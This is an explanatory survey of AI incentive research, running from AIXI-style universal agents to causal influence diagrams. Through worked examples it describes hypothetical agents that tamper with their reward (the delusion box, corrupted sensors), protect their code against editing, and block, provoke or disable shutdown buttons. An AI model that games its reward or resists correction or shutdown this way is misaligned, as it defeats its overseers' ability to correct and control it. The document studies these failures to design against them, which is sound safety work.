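# Causal influence diagrams: from the theory of universal agents to tests on practical AI systems

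## Reinforcement learning, causal influence diagrams and what counts as a test

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent an agent's decisions, the objective it maximises and the parts of the world that lie between them. Its arrows show what affects what, and what information the agent has when it decides. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) proposed using these graphs to identify which parts of its environment an AI system could have reason to learn about or influence. The parts that worry safety researchers include the program that computes the system's reward, its users' opinions and its off switch.

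Researchers studied these worries before they used causal influence diagrams. Much of the earlier theory concerned universal agents, which are idealised agents with unlimited computation that plan over all computable environments (AIXI is the standard example). Theorems about universal agents are exact, but nobody can build such an agent. A proof that one would tamper with its reward doesn't establish whether a recommender system would. Earlier researchers also tended to write a new mathematical model for each worry, which made the results hard to compare.

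The hypothesis behind CIDs is that an agent's incentive to tamper depends on how its actions, its reward and the world are connected, and that these connections can be the same for an agent with unlimited computing power and a practical AI system. If so, a graph of the connections might extend the results about universal agents to practical systems. Whether it does must be tested partly by experiment.

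### Agents, rewards and policies

Everitt, Hammond and colleagues define an agent as a system that acts as if it were trying to steer the world in some direction. Because of the "as if", the definition requires no inner life and covers animals, companies and software. In reinforcement learning, engineers give the agent its direction through a reward, which is a number the agent receives at each step. The agent learns to make the total reward large.

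The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step t, the world is in a state S_t and the agent takes an action A_t. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′ after action a in state s. A reward function assigns a reward R_t to each state.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a small gridworld as its running example. The grid contains some rocks, a diamond and a goal area. The agent moves one cell at a time and pushes a rock or diamond by walking into it. The reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there.

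In an episode of ten states, if the diamond reaches the goal area in the fourth state and stays there alone, the agent collects a reward of 1 in each of states four to ten, a total of 7. If the agent instead pushes a rock into the goal area in the sixth state, the reward drops to 0 from that state on and the total is 2.

A policy gives, for every state, the action to take or the probability of taking each action. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward. Here, an optimal policy gets the diamond in as early as possible and keeps the rocks out. There can be several optimal policies, for instance when two routes to the diamond are equally short.

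The setting assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, that the transition probabilities stay the same over time, and that the agent can freely select its actions. Everitt and colleagues argue that these assumptions roughly match how people already think about agents and the universe, though the match can require defining the state very broadly. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state might be the position of the dirt and the furniture. For an agent interacting with the wider world, they suggest that it may have to be the state of the entire universe. They do not accept the further assumption that a designer can always choose rewards so that maximising them amounts to doing the task.

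### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and arrows between nodes, with no loops. In a standard example, a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm leads the security company to call. The graph has arrows from burglar to alarm, from earthquake to alarm, and from alarm to call.

An arrow gets its causal meaning from the idea of an intervention, in which someone outside the system sets a variable to a value. The intervention do(X = x) replaces whatever normally determines X with the constant x and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. It can affect variables downstream of X but not those upstream. For example, a technician who sets off the alarm by hand causes the phone to ring but does not cause a burglary.

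Seeing that X = x and making X = x can therefore have quite different consequences. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives an example. A sprinkler is on half the time, and the grass is healthy with probability 0.9 when it is on and 0.1 when it is off. Seeing healthy grass raises the probability that the sprinkler is on to 0.9, but transplanting healthy grass into the garden tells us nothing about the sprinkler, so P(sprinkler on | do(grass healthy)) stays at 0.5. Intervening on the sprinkler does change the grass, and P(grass healthy | do(sprinkler on)) is 0.9.

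If an agent controls the sprinkler and receives a reward of 1 for healthy grass, the sprinkler becomes a decision instead of a random event. The expected reward is 0.9 for turning it on and 0.1 for leaving it off, so the optimal policy is to turn it on. Adding a decision and a reward makes the graph an influence diagram, which decision analysts have used for decades to help people choose well. An ordinary influence diagram guarantees a causal interpretation only for the effects of decisions, whereas every arrow in a causal influence diagram is causal, so an analyst can ask about interventions anywhere in the graph.

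In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) also changed what the diagram is for. They treat the decision-maker as a machine learning system trained on some objective, and use the diagram to predict what that system will do.

### The diagram, arrow by arrow

In the usual drawing style, a square is a decision node, a diamond is a utility node (part of what the agent maximises) and a circle is a chance node (any other variable). Some early papers draw utility nodes as octagons. Solid arrows go into chance and utility nodes and show causal influence. Dotted arrows, called information links, go into decision nodes and show what the agent can observe when it chooses.

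A Markov decision process with two decisions has eight nodes: states S1, S2 and S3 as circles, actions A1 and A2 as squares, and rewards R1, R2 and R3 as diamonds. Nine arrows connect them:

- S1 → A1 and S2 → A2, both dotted. The agent sees where everything stands before it moves.
- S1 → S2 and A1 → S2, both solid. The second layout of the grid depends on the first layout and the first move.
- S2 → S3 and A2 → S3, both solid, for the same reason one step later.
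- S1 → R1, S2 → R2 and S3 → R3, all solid. Each reward depends only on what is in the goal area at that moment.

The missing arrows are as informative as the ones drawn. No arrow runs from A1 to R2, so the first move can affect the second reward only by changing the state. No chain of arrows leads from A1 to R1, so no agent, however capable, can change the first reward. No arrow leaves any reward, so the reward's value itself has no effect on the grid.

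A missing arrow can also represent what the agent does not know. If the agent does not know the reward function, the diagram gains a circle for the unknown part, with solid arrows into R1, R2 and R3 but no dotted arrow into either action. A2 also gains information links from the earlier states, actions and rewards, because these now provide evidence about the unknown part.

A causal influence diagram shows structure without numbers, so many different worlds fit the same diagram. Adding functions and probabilities for everything except the decisions produces a structural causal influence model (SCIM). An analyst can use it to compute the effects of interventions, as well as counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened had something been different.

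### What the graph leaves out

Those eight nodes don't specify a neural network. A decision node has no mechanism until someone supplies a policy, which can come from a lookup table, a large network or a universal agent with infinite computing power. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, presents this as an advantage because the graph often suffices to infer important aspects of an agent's incentives "with minimal assumptions about implementation details". Researchers can also compare rival designs in the same notation. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) drew several proposals for training safe, very general AI systems this way, showing what each system would optimise and what each proposal assumed about cause and effect.

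Replacing one network architecture with another doesn't change the diagram, but changing the learning algorithm may, because some algorithms in effect ignore certain causal links when they update. Whoever draws the diagram therefore has to know something about how the system learns.

Because a CID leaves out the machinery, it describes what an optimal policy would gain but not what a trained network will do. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues concede in their 2019 paper that the assumption of perfect rationality is "almost always unrealistic", but defend it on the ground that systems approach rational behaviour as they become more intelligent. That defence is reasonable for a system that keeps getting better at the objective in the diagram. It is weaker for a network that becomes more capable while pursuing something that merely correlated with reward during training, because such a network need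 not approach the optimal policy.

Somebody also has to know the graph. Some arrows are easy, since the engineers who wrote the reward function know what goes into it. It is harder to know whether a recommended video changes a viewer's politics. A fixed graph is also poorly suited to situations in which one event changes the connections between the others.

### Direct and indirect tests

The tutorial *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) ends with a two-stage scheme. The first stage builds a causal model of a real agent, and the second uses that model to draw conclusions about whether the agent is safe. Theorems can justify much of the second stage. The first stage is a matter of judgement, and experiments are most needed there.

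A direct test is an experiment that researchers design to check a prediction drawn from an incentive analysis. Everitt and colleagues describe one in their progress summary. They drew diagrams for several learning algorithms, used the diagrams to predict which algorithms would try to disable an off switch, and then ran the algorithms in gridworlds. An indirect test also bears on such a prediction, but researchers did not design it for that purpose. If a team gives a language model access to the code that scores it and watches whether the model edits the code, the result is relevant to claims about reward tampering even if the team doesn't know about CIDs.

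Direct and indirect tests each have advantages. In a direct test, the prediction comes first, so nobody can redraw the diagram to suit the result. However, direct tests are easiest to run in toy worlds, where the experimenters know the graph because they programmed it. Success there shows that a learning algorithm came close enough to the optimum in a small environment, but it falls well short of showing that the analysis holds for a deployed product. Indirect tests can involve systems that people actually use, but they are weaker evidence because someone must draw the diagram afterwards, when it can usually be made to fit the result.

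Direct tests are also scarce. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues ended their 2021 paper by calling for empirical checks of their designs. Three years later, Carey counted only "a handful" of follow-on works that had tried to use incentive concepts in practical experiments. He suggests this is partly because applying the concepts requires causal knowledge that developers of current systems often lack.

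Which results would count against an incentive analysis depends on what a diagram can establish. An agent can gain reward by influencing a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision through that variable to its reward. If there is no such chain, the incentive is absent whatever numbers one fills in. A chain makes the incentive possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a variable may not actually depend on the variables that point to it. Everitt and colleagues therefore hold that a diagram can establish the absence of an instrumental goal (something the agent pursues as a means to reward) but never its presence.

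Suppose the gridworld also has a lamp that affects nothing else, with a switch on one of the tiles. The graph then has an arrow from the action to the lamp but none out of the lamp, so an optimal agent gains nothing from the lamp. The agent will still turn it on if the shortest route to the diamond crosses the switch, but this is a side effect and not evidence against the analysis. An agent with time to spare may also wander over the switch. This isn't evidence against the analysis either, because an optimal policy can include pointless actions that don't reduce its reward.

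If a trained agent regularly gives up reward to reach the switch, and follows the switch when the experimenters move it, then the diagram does not describe that agent, though the theorem still holds. The lamp may help the agent's camera find the diamond, in which case the diagram is missing an arrow. Or training may have produced something other than a good policy for the stated reward.

The opposite result, in which the graph permits tampering but the agent does not tamper, is much harder to interpret. The particular probabilities and rewards may give the agent no reason to tamper, or the agent may be too weak to find out how. On the first possibility, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues cite a theorem that when the structure of an ordinary causal graph allows two variables to depend on each other, almost every choice of probabilities makes them do so. They expect something similar to hold for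 incentives. Even if it does, the dependence could be tiny, and the graph does not show how strong it is. To get a prediction that could fail, researchers have to specify the probabilities and rewards and compute the optimal policy, which is straightforward in a gridworld but far from feasible for a chatbot and its users.

An incentive analysis risks becoming unfalsifiable if every failed prediction is blamed on a wrong diagram or an imperfectly trained agent. A comparison reduces that risk. Experimenters train the same kind of agent on two designs whose graphs differ only in that the first has a path from the agent's decisions to the reward through, say, the reward program. They first confirm that the agent tampers under the first design. If it tampers just as much under the second, the missing path made no difference to what the agent learned, and the analysis failed to predict the behaviour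 it was meant to explain.

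## Tampering and shutdown in idealised agents, 2007 to 2018

Between 2007 and 2018, researchers worked out what an agent with unlimited computing power would do if it could tamper with its reward, rewrite its program or block its off switch. Most of them started from AIXI, a universal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

### AIXI

At each step AIXI takes an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r. It assumes only that some computer program generates what it sees. At step k it chooses the action

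a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] · Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1 r_1…o_m r_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The parts are easiest to read from right to left:

- ℓ(q) is the length in bits of a program q, and 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the weight AIXI gives to q. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler explanations count for more.
- U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs that, given the agent's actions as input, output exactly what the agent has seen so far followed by the future it is considering.
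- r_k + … + r_m is the total reward from now until the last step, m.
- The alternating Σ and max signs describe planning. AIXI averages over what it might see next, and assumes that it will then take the best action available, and so on to step m.

Suppose only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 0.8. If the left lever gives a reward of 1 under the shorter program and 0 under the longer one, and the right lever does the reverse, the expected reward is 0.8 for the left lever and 0.2 for the right, so AIXI pulls the left lever.

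Nobody can run this calculation in full. As *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) explains, AIXI would have to search an infinite number of possible environments. Some candidate programs also run forever without producing the next output, and no general procedure can identify all of them. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as "only limit-computable", which means that a computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but could never confirm that it had settled.

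### A machine that rewrites itself by proof

AIXI cannot rewrite itself, because its own program is not part of its environment. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, in the version he published in 2007, can rewrite any part of its code. *Gödel Machines* describes initial software that contains axioms about the hardware, the software itself and a utility function, along with a program that searches for proofs. The machine replaces its code only after proving that the replacement is useful according to that utility function.

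Schmidhuber claimed that every such rewrite is globally optimal, because the machine must first prove that switching now is better than continuing to search, which includes the chance of finding an even better rewrite later. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he added that if the machine has no provably useful rewrite, humans won't find one either. This is true only of rewrites whose usefulness follows from the axioms, since a programmer can also adopt a change because it worked well in trials.

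The same rule protects the machine's goals, since the machine can change its utility function only if it proves that the change is useful according to the present one. However, this protection depends on the quality of the proof system. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) studied agents that approve changes to themselves by proof. Such an agent has to reason about a successor that also reasons by proof, and Gödel-style results limit how far it can trust that successor. If designers make the proof system too powerful, it becomes inconsistent and the agent may approve obviously bad changes, but if they make it too weak, the agent cannot approve obviously good ones.

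### The delusion box

A stable utility function doesn't help if it rewards the wrong thing. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a small program to the box. The box runs the program on whatever the world sends back, and the agent sees only the result. Ring and Orseau studied incomputable agents because only these are guaranteed to find the best strategy.

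Their reinforcement-learning agent reads its reward from its observations, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 forever. Suppose the agent assigns probability P to the box existing and expects an average reward of r̄ without using it. Using the box is then worth more than P per step. Not using it is worth less than P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would receive the full reward of 1 whenever there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is two thirds when r̄ is 0.5 and about 0.91 when r̄ is 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become this confident.

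They compared this agent with three others:

- A goal-seeking agent has a goal defined by its observations and prefers to reach it early. It uses the box to show itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success.
- A prediction-seeking agent gets utility for predicting its next observation. It programs the box to output something predictable.
- A knowledge-seeking agent gets utility for ruling out possible environments. It learns nothing from observations it wrote itself, so it has no reason to keep using the box.

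Ring and Orseau next let the environment read and overwrite the agent's program. In their simplest case, the environment can only replace the program with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the delusion box to output 0. A reward-maximising agent with a delusion box then receives 1 at every step in which its own program is intact, and less if the simpleton has replaced it. Its utility therefore equals that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. So an agent rewarded for sorting parcels, for example, could come to resist anyone who tries to edit it.

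Ring and Orseau called these results "statements" supported by "arguments", and reserved "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous work. The survival result covers a special case in which the box fakes the agent's reward but the agent can still see its true surroundings. But the main argument about reward is short enough to check by hand and doesn't rely on anything specific to AIXI. It requires only that utility depends on observations, that the agent can alter its observations, and that the agent plans well enough to exploit this.

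The companion paper *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) gave the environment read-only access to the agent's code. In its Simpleton Gambit, the environment offers an agent a very high reward for turning itself into a simpleton. The environment must be able to read the code because the reward depends on whether the agent has made the change. According to the *Simpleton Gambit* wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, a utility maximiser accepts because the offer exceeds anything else it could get. If the agent is wrong about the offer, it ends up with very little and can no longer do anything about it.

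### Changing what the agent maximises

Two remedies from the same period replace the reward signal with something harder to fake. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) argued that agents built to maximise reward will alter their environments to get it, whether or not this achieves what their designers wanted. He proposed giving the agent a pool of possible utility functions and a rule for updating their probabilities as it gains experience. The agent values a history h at Σ_U P(U | h)·U(h), the average utility of h across the pool, weighted by how likely each function is to be the right one.

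This makes the updating rule P(U | h) a target for tampering. Suppose the pool contains "collect diamonds" and "collect rocks", and the agent can collect either one diamond or three rocks. If the rule gives "collect rocks" a probability of 1 whenever the user says "rocks", the agent gains by tricking the user into saying it. If the rule instead treats the user's words as evidence of what the user wanted all along, an answer obtained by trickery provides no evidence, and the agent gains nothing. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) studied this kind of manipulation. He reported a full solution for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but cautioned that nobody yet knew how to build general agents with the features the solution required.

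Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, defined utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. The agent first learns which variables in the world explain what it sees, then computes utility from its estimate of those variables.

In one of his two examples, the agent has a sensor that shows it a true-or-false variable in the world. The variable keeps its value for four steps and is then set at random. The agent receives a utility of 1 whenever its previous action matched the variable, and it can overwrite its own sensor. With the sensor working, it predicts the variable correctly on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it overwrites the sensor, it can only guess, and the average falls to 0.5. An agent that maximises this utility therefore leaves the sensor alone.

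Hibbard acknowledged that he had shown this only by example. In both examples the agent can predict the variables in the world but not affect them, so the examples are weaker evidence about an agent that is supposed to change the world. He also pointed out that an agent in a deterministic world would place no extra value on its sensors once it had an accurate model. And the designers have to describe what they care about well enough for the agent to find it in a model that doesn't yet exist.

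He then asked whether such an agent would rewrite its utility function so that it could delude itself after all, and proved that it would not if three conditions hold: the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, it changes itself only for a strict improvement, and the environment can neither read nor write its program. The third condition excludes the Simpleton Gambit. The proof is by contradiction. If some replacement were strictly better, it would at some point choose an action worth more than the original agent's choice. But the agent evaluates both actions with its current utility function, and the original agent already chooses the best action by that measure.

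### Which agents keep their utility function

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued informally that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because a future self with the same goals is more likely to achieve them. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) found that this depends on how the agent evaluates the future. In its model, one part of every action affects the world and the other selects the policy or utility function the agent will have at the next step.

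Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, it can submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent submits it depends on which utility function it uses to judge the future and whether it predicts that the change will alter its later moves.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose good play earns 0.6 per step, careless play earns 0.1, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Playing well forever is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. An agent that always gets utility 1 stops caring about chess, so it plays carelessly from then on.

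| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Later moves it expects after the change | Value of playing on | Value of making the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Its present policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | Its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Those of its changed self | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent provably makes the change, because a constant utility of 1 gives a total of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and no policy can exceed that. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it predicts the same future either way. It might make the change by accident, or damage its own circuits. The realistic agent refuses. The 1.5 in the table is 0.6 for the present move plus 0.9 for all the careless moves that follow.

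Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later switches to also acts optimally by the original utility function. At each step, adopting a successor that would act badly after some observation has a lower expected value, because the agent gives every observation a probability above zero. An optimal agent therefore picks a different successor. This improves on Hibbard's result because it covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties arbitrarily. The guarantee applies only to situations the agent actually reaches.

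Everitt and colleagues call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", because they measure performance by the same utility function the agent maximises. They also assume that the agent's observations and utility do not depend on its self-modifications, which rules out the Simpleton Gambit, as Hibbard's assumption did. Without this assumption, a realistic agent might well become a simpleton for a large enough reward, since doing so could yield more utility under its original utility function.

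### The shutdown button

Everitt and colleagues note that if designers specify the utility function wrongly, the realistic agent will resist their attempts to fix it, because it protects the function it has. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies this problem in a simplified case with a shutdown button. The agent acts once, its operators press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. It should shut down if they press the button, and it should not prevent them from pressing it or trick them into pressing it.

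The obvious design gives the agent its normal utility U_N if nobody presses the shutdown button, and a utility U_S for shutting down if somebody does. If normal operation is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 2, the agent gains by preventing the press. If shutting down is worth 20 instead, the agent gains by getting someone to press the button. Setting the two utilities equal by hand doesn't work because their values depend on the agent's first action.

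Utility indifference, an idea from Armstrong's earlier work, automatically balances the normal and shutdown utilities. After a first action a, let V(a) be the best normal utility the agent can expect given that nobody presses the button, and W(a) the best shutdown utility it can expect given that somebody does. The designers add V(a) − W(a) to the agent's utility whenever somebody presses the button, which makes both outcomes worth V(a). If p is the probability of a press, the agent's expected utility is p·V(a) + (1 − p)·V(a) = V(a), so it gains nothing by changing p.

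However, the agent now picks the first action with the highest V(a), so it plans as if nobody will ever press the button. If it could save a little memory by deleting its shutdown routine, it would. Deleting the routine lowers W(a), but the correction exactly offsets the loss. For the same reason, the agent has no incentive to make sure any new agents it builds obey the button.

The agent can also gain from the way V(a) depends on the button. Suppose a project succeeds half the time, with a utility of 10 for success and 0 for failure, so V(a) is normally 5. If the agent arranges for its operators to press the button exactly when the project is failing, the project succeeds whenever the button is not pressed. V(a) rises to 10, although the project is no more likely to succeed. This happens because V(a) is conditioned on the button being unpressed, which is different from intervening to keep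 it unpressed. If the designers compute V(a) under that intervention, the project still fails half the time and V(a) stays at 5. This removes the gain from arranging when people press the button, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to keep its shutdown routine. Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

An agent with no shutdown button can still have a preference about shutdown that its designers didn't intend. AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can sum to less than 1, because some of the programs it considers stop producing output. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpreted the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying. Death contributes 0 to total reward, so if rewards run from 0 to 1, AIXI never gains by dying. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, 0 becomes the highest possible reward,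 so death is at least as good as any alternative. The same subtraction would not change the preferences of an agent that cannot die.

### Rewards that are wrong in some states

The delusion box is an extreme case, since the agent can write any observation. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied the more ordinary problem of a reward signal that is wrong in some states because of a faulty sensor or a software bug. In their corrupt reward Markov decision process, each state has a true reward and an observed reward, which may be corrupt. The agent sees the observed reward, but the researchers score the agent by the true one.

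Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that, without restrictions on which rewards may be corrupt, the worst-case loss of any policy is at least half that of the worst possible policy. Suppose an agent observes the same reward in two rooms. In one possible world, the first room is truly worth 1 per step and the second is worth 0. In another, the values are reversed. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends 70% of its time in the first room, it averages 0.7 in one world and 0.3 in the other. No policy can guarantee an average above 0.5. The general proof uses the same reversal. More computing power doesn't help, because the missing information is not in the data.

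Limiting the number of corrupt states isn't enough on its own. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If a broken sensor in the kitchen reports a reward of 1, the agent has no other evidence about the kitchen's reward to check that reading against.

If an agent gets feedback about states other than its current one, it can compare reports. Suppose at most q states give corrupt reports, and the agent can learn about the kitchen from 2q + 1 states. At least q + 1 of the reports are then correct, so the agent can take the majority. With one corrupt state, three reports are enough. An agent that uses inverse reinforcement learning, inferring a goal by watching a person act, can learn about places it has never visited. Everitt and colleagues found that such richer data can sometimes completely overcome errors from faulty sensors.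 The majority argument fails, though, if one mistake affects most of the reports, for example because the same misled person supplied them all.

Everitt and colleagues also had the agent choose at random among states that look good enough, instead of taking the one with the highest observed reward. If 100 states look good and one of them is corrupt, a maximiser may settle permanently in the corrupt one, while an agent that chooses at random picks it 1% of the time. This gives only partial protection and requires most of the good-looking states to be good.

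### What a builder could take from this

Anyone using these results had to work out which assumptions a real system satisfied. Hibbard's proof and the 2016 theorems both require that the world doesn't respond to the agent's changes to itself. That assumption can easily fail, because a company that runs an AI system can read its code and may replace it. Utility indifference requires someone to compute the correction accurately, and the majority argument requires a limit on the number of corrupt states. In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues complained that it had not always been clear what safety property each method provided or under what assumptions. Their examples included Hibbard's specific cases and Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 work on safely interruptible agents, which did not spell out how its definition affected an agent's incentives.

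It was also unclear which ideal agent a practical algorithm resembled. The 2016 paper mentions Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms that learn the value of each action by trial and error, but only to exclude them. Its framework defines a policy as a rule that maps the agent's whole history to an action. A learning algorithm is one such rule, so an agent that improves with experience is not modifying itself. This definition is consistent, but it can't be used to predict what a Q-learner will do if it can reach the program that computes its reward. The learner trains on whatever reward arrives, which makes it look hedonistic. Unlike the hedonistic agent, it has no model for predicting the benefit of tampering, so it would have to discover that benefit by trial and error.

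Everitt's doctoral thesis, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), moved the discussion closer to practical reinforcement learning. He classified the ways such agents' goals can diverge from their designers' and suggested modest changes to address each, but acknowledged that much work remained to turn the suggestions into practical algorithms. From 2019 he and his colleagues drew the agents as causal influence diagrams. In such a diagram, the absence of an arrow from the reward function to the next state of the world represents the assumption that the world does not respond to changes in the agent's reward function.

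## Reading incentives off a causal diagram, 2019 to 2022

Drawing the arrows is only half of an incentive analysis. An analyst also needs rules for what follows from them. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues gave rules that answer four questions about a variable in a diagram with one decision:

- Value of information: would the agent do better if it could observe the variable before deciding?
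- Response incentive: does every optimal policy change its decision when someone changes the variable?
- Value of control: would the agent do better if it could also choose how the variable behaves?
- Instrumental control incentive: can the agent's decision change its utility by way of the variable?

Each concept is defined in terms of expected utility and has a test that uses only the diagram's arrows. The tests are sound, meaning that if a variable fails, it lacks the incentive under any choice of functions and probabilities. They are also complete, meaning that if a variable passes, at least one such choice produces the incentive, so no test that uses only the graph can correctly rule out more variables.

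### The model behind the diagram

The definitions need a structural causal influence model (SCIM), which has four parts:

- G is a causal influence diagram in which each variable has a finite number of possible values.
- ℰ is a set of noise variables, one for each variable in the diagram. They stand for everything the diagram leaves out.
- F is a set of functions, one for each variable except the decision. Each function computes its variable from the variables with arrows into it and from its own noise variable.
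- P is a probability distribution over the noise variables, which are independent of each other.

Once someone chooses a policy for the decision, the noise determines everything else, so an analyst can rerun the same situation with one thing changed.

The main example in *Agent Incentives* is a system that chooses posts to show a user and tries to maximise clicks. In a stripped-down version, the decision D is a neutral or a polarising post, O is the user's opinion after seeing it, and the utility U is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Arrows run from D to O, from D to U and from O to U. The user starts out moderate. A neutral post leaves them moderate and a polarising post polarises them. With invented numbers, the chance of a click is as follows:

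| Post | User's opinion | Probability of a click |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | Moderate | 0.5 |
| Polarising | Polarised | 0.7 |
| Polarising | Still moderate | 0.4 |
| Neutral | Polarised | 0.6 |

The last two rows never happen unless someone intervenes on the user's opinion, but the function for U has to cover them.

Suppose the noise variable for U is a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and the user clicks if the number is at most ten times the probability in the table. If the system shows a polarising post and the number is 6, the user clicks, because 6 is less than 7. If the analyst keeps the post and the number the same but holds the opinion at moderate, the user doesn't click, because 6 is more than 4. Functions and noise are necessary in the model because the probabilities alone don't determine what this particular user would have done.

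### Value of information

The value of information of a variable X is the best expected utility the agent can get when it observes X, minus the best it can get when it doesn't. If X is a fair coin and the agent earns 1 for naming the side it landed on, its best expected utility is 1 with the observation and 0.5 without it, so the value of information is 0.5. The concept makes sense only for variables that the decision does not affect, since an agent cannot observe the consequences of a decision before making it.

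The graphical test relies on d-separation, a standard rule for working out whether learning one variable can tell you anything about another, given what you already know. Information can travel along a path in either direction, with or against the arrows. Whether it gets past a variable B in the middle of the path depends on how the arrows meet there:

- In a chain, A → B → C, information passes unless you already know B.
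- In a fork, A ← B → C, information also passes unless you already know B.
- In a collider, A → B ← C, information passes only if you know B or something downstream of B. A burglary and an earthquake are unrelated, but if you know that the alarm rang, hearing about an earthquake makes a burglary less likely.

Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked.

The theorem is that a diagram admits value of information for X if and only if, given the decision and the agent's other observations, an open path connects X to a utility node downstream of the decision.

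The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues applies this test to a system that recommends a calorie intake to make its user fitter. Fitness depends on the recommendation and on the user's physical activity, which the system can't observe. Activity also determines the step count on a fitness tracker, and the tracker estimates walking distance from the step count alone. The system sees both the step count and this estimate.

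The step count can be useful because it is connected to fitness by the fork step count ← activity → fitness, and the system doesn't know the activity. The estimated distance adds nothing because its path to fitness runs through the step count, which the system already knows. Activity has value of information, even though the system can't observe it, because it has an arrow directly into fitness. In practice, the system may infer activity from the step count, or find a way to observe it that the diagram omits. The 2019 paper compares this to a poker player who sneaks a look at an opponent's cards.

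An open path makes the observation informative, but not necessarily useful. Suppose fitness is an activity score plus a fixed bonus for eating 2,000 calories a day. The step count then helps predict fitness, but the best recommendation is 2,000 calories whatever the count. To prove the test complete, one must therefore construct a model in which seeing X changes what the agent should do, not just one in which X and the utility are related. Everitt and colleagues point out that an attempted proof by Nielsen and Jensen in 1999 missed this step.

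### Response incentives

An observation that fails the value-of-information test is called nonrequisite. Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations gives the minimal reduction of the diagram. In the fitness example, this deletes only the link from the estimated distance to the recommendation.

The deletion is harmless because there is always an optimal policy that ignores nonrequisite observations. If an optimal policy uses the estimated distance, we can give it the same made-up distance every day without changing its expected utility, because the true estimate adds no information about fitness once the step count is known.

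A diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path (one that follows the arrows) from X to the decision. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a university that trains a system to predict applicants' grades. In their hypothetical population, race affects which high school an applicant attended, the school affects the applicant's education, and education affects the grade. Gender has no effect on any of these. The system receives each applicant's high school and gender as input.

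The link from gender is nonrequisite and disappears in the minimal reduction. A predictor may still respond to gender, but this does not make it more accurate. The path from race through high school to the predicted grade remains. So if the functions and probabilities make the school useful enough, every optimal predictor would give some applicants a different prediction had their race been different. Researchers call this counterfactual unfairness. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when the attribute has a response incentive.

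Hiding the high school from the system removes the response incentive on race, but it also gives race value of information. When the system could see the school, an applicant's race added no information about the grade. Now it does, so if the university later adds a feature that correlates with race, such as a postcode, the system can use it to help predict the grade.

Designers want an agent with an off switch to have a response incentive, because without that incentive the agent can be optimal while ignoring the switch. But the test doesn't distinguish good responses from bad ones. An agent that barricades the door when someone presses the switch is responding to it as much as an agent that stops. Everitt, Fox and colleagues acknowledge this in *Incentives from a causal perspective* and hope for a finer analysis of when an agent will respond appropriately.

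### Value of control

Decision analysts define value of control by imagining a wizard who offers to set a variable however the agent likes. If the agent would pay for the service, the variable has positive value of control. Formally, X has positive value of control if

max_π E[U] < max_{π, g} E[U_g]

where π is the agent's policy and g is a new function for X, which can use only the variables with arrows into X and X's own noise. A diagram admits positive value of control for X if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to a utility node.

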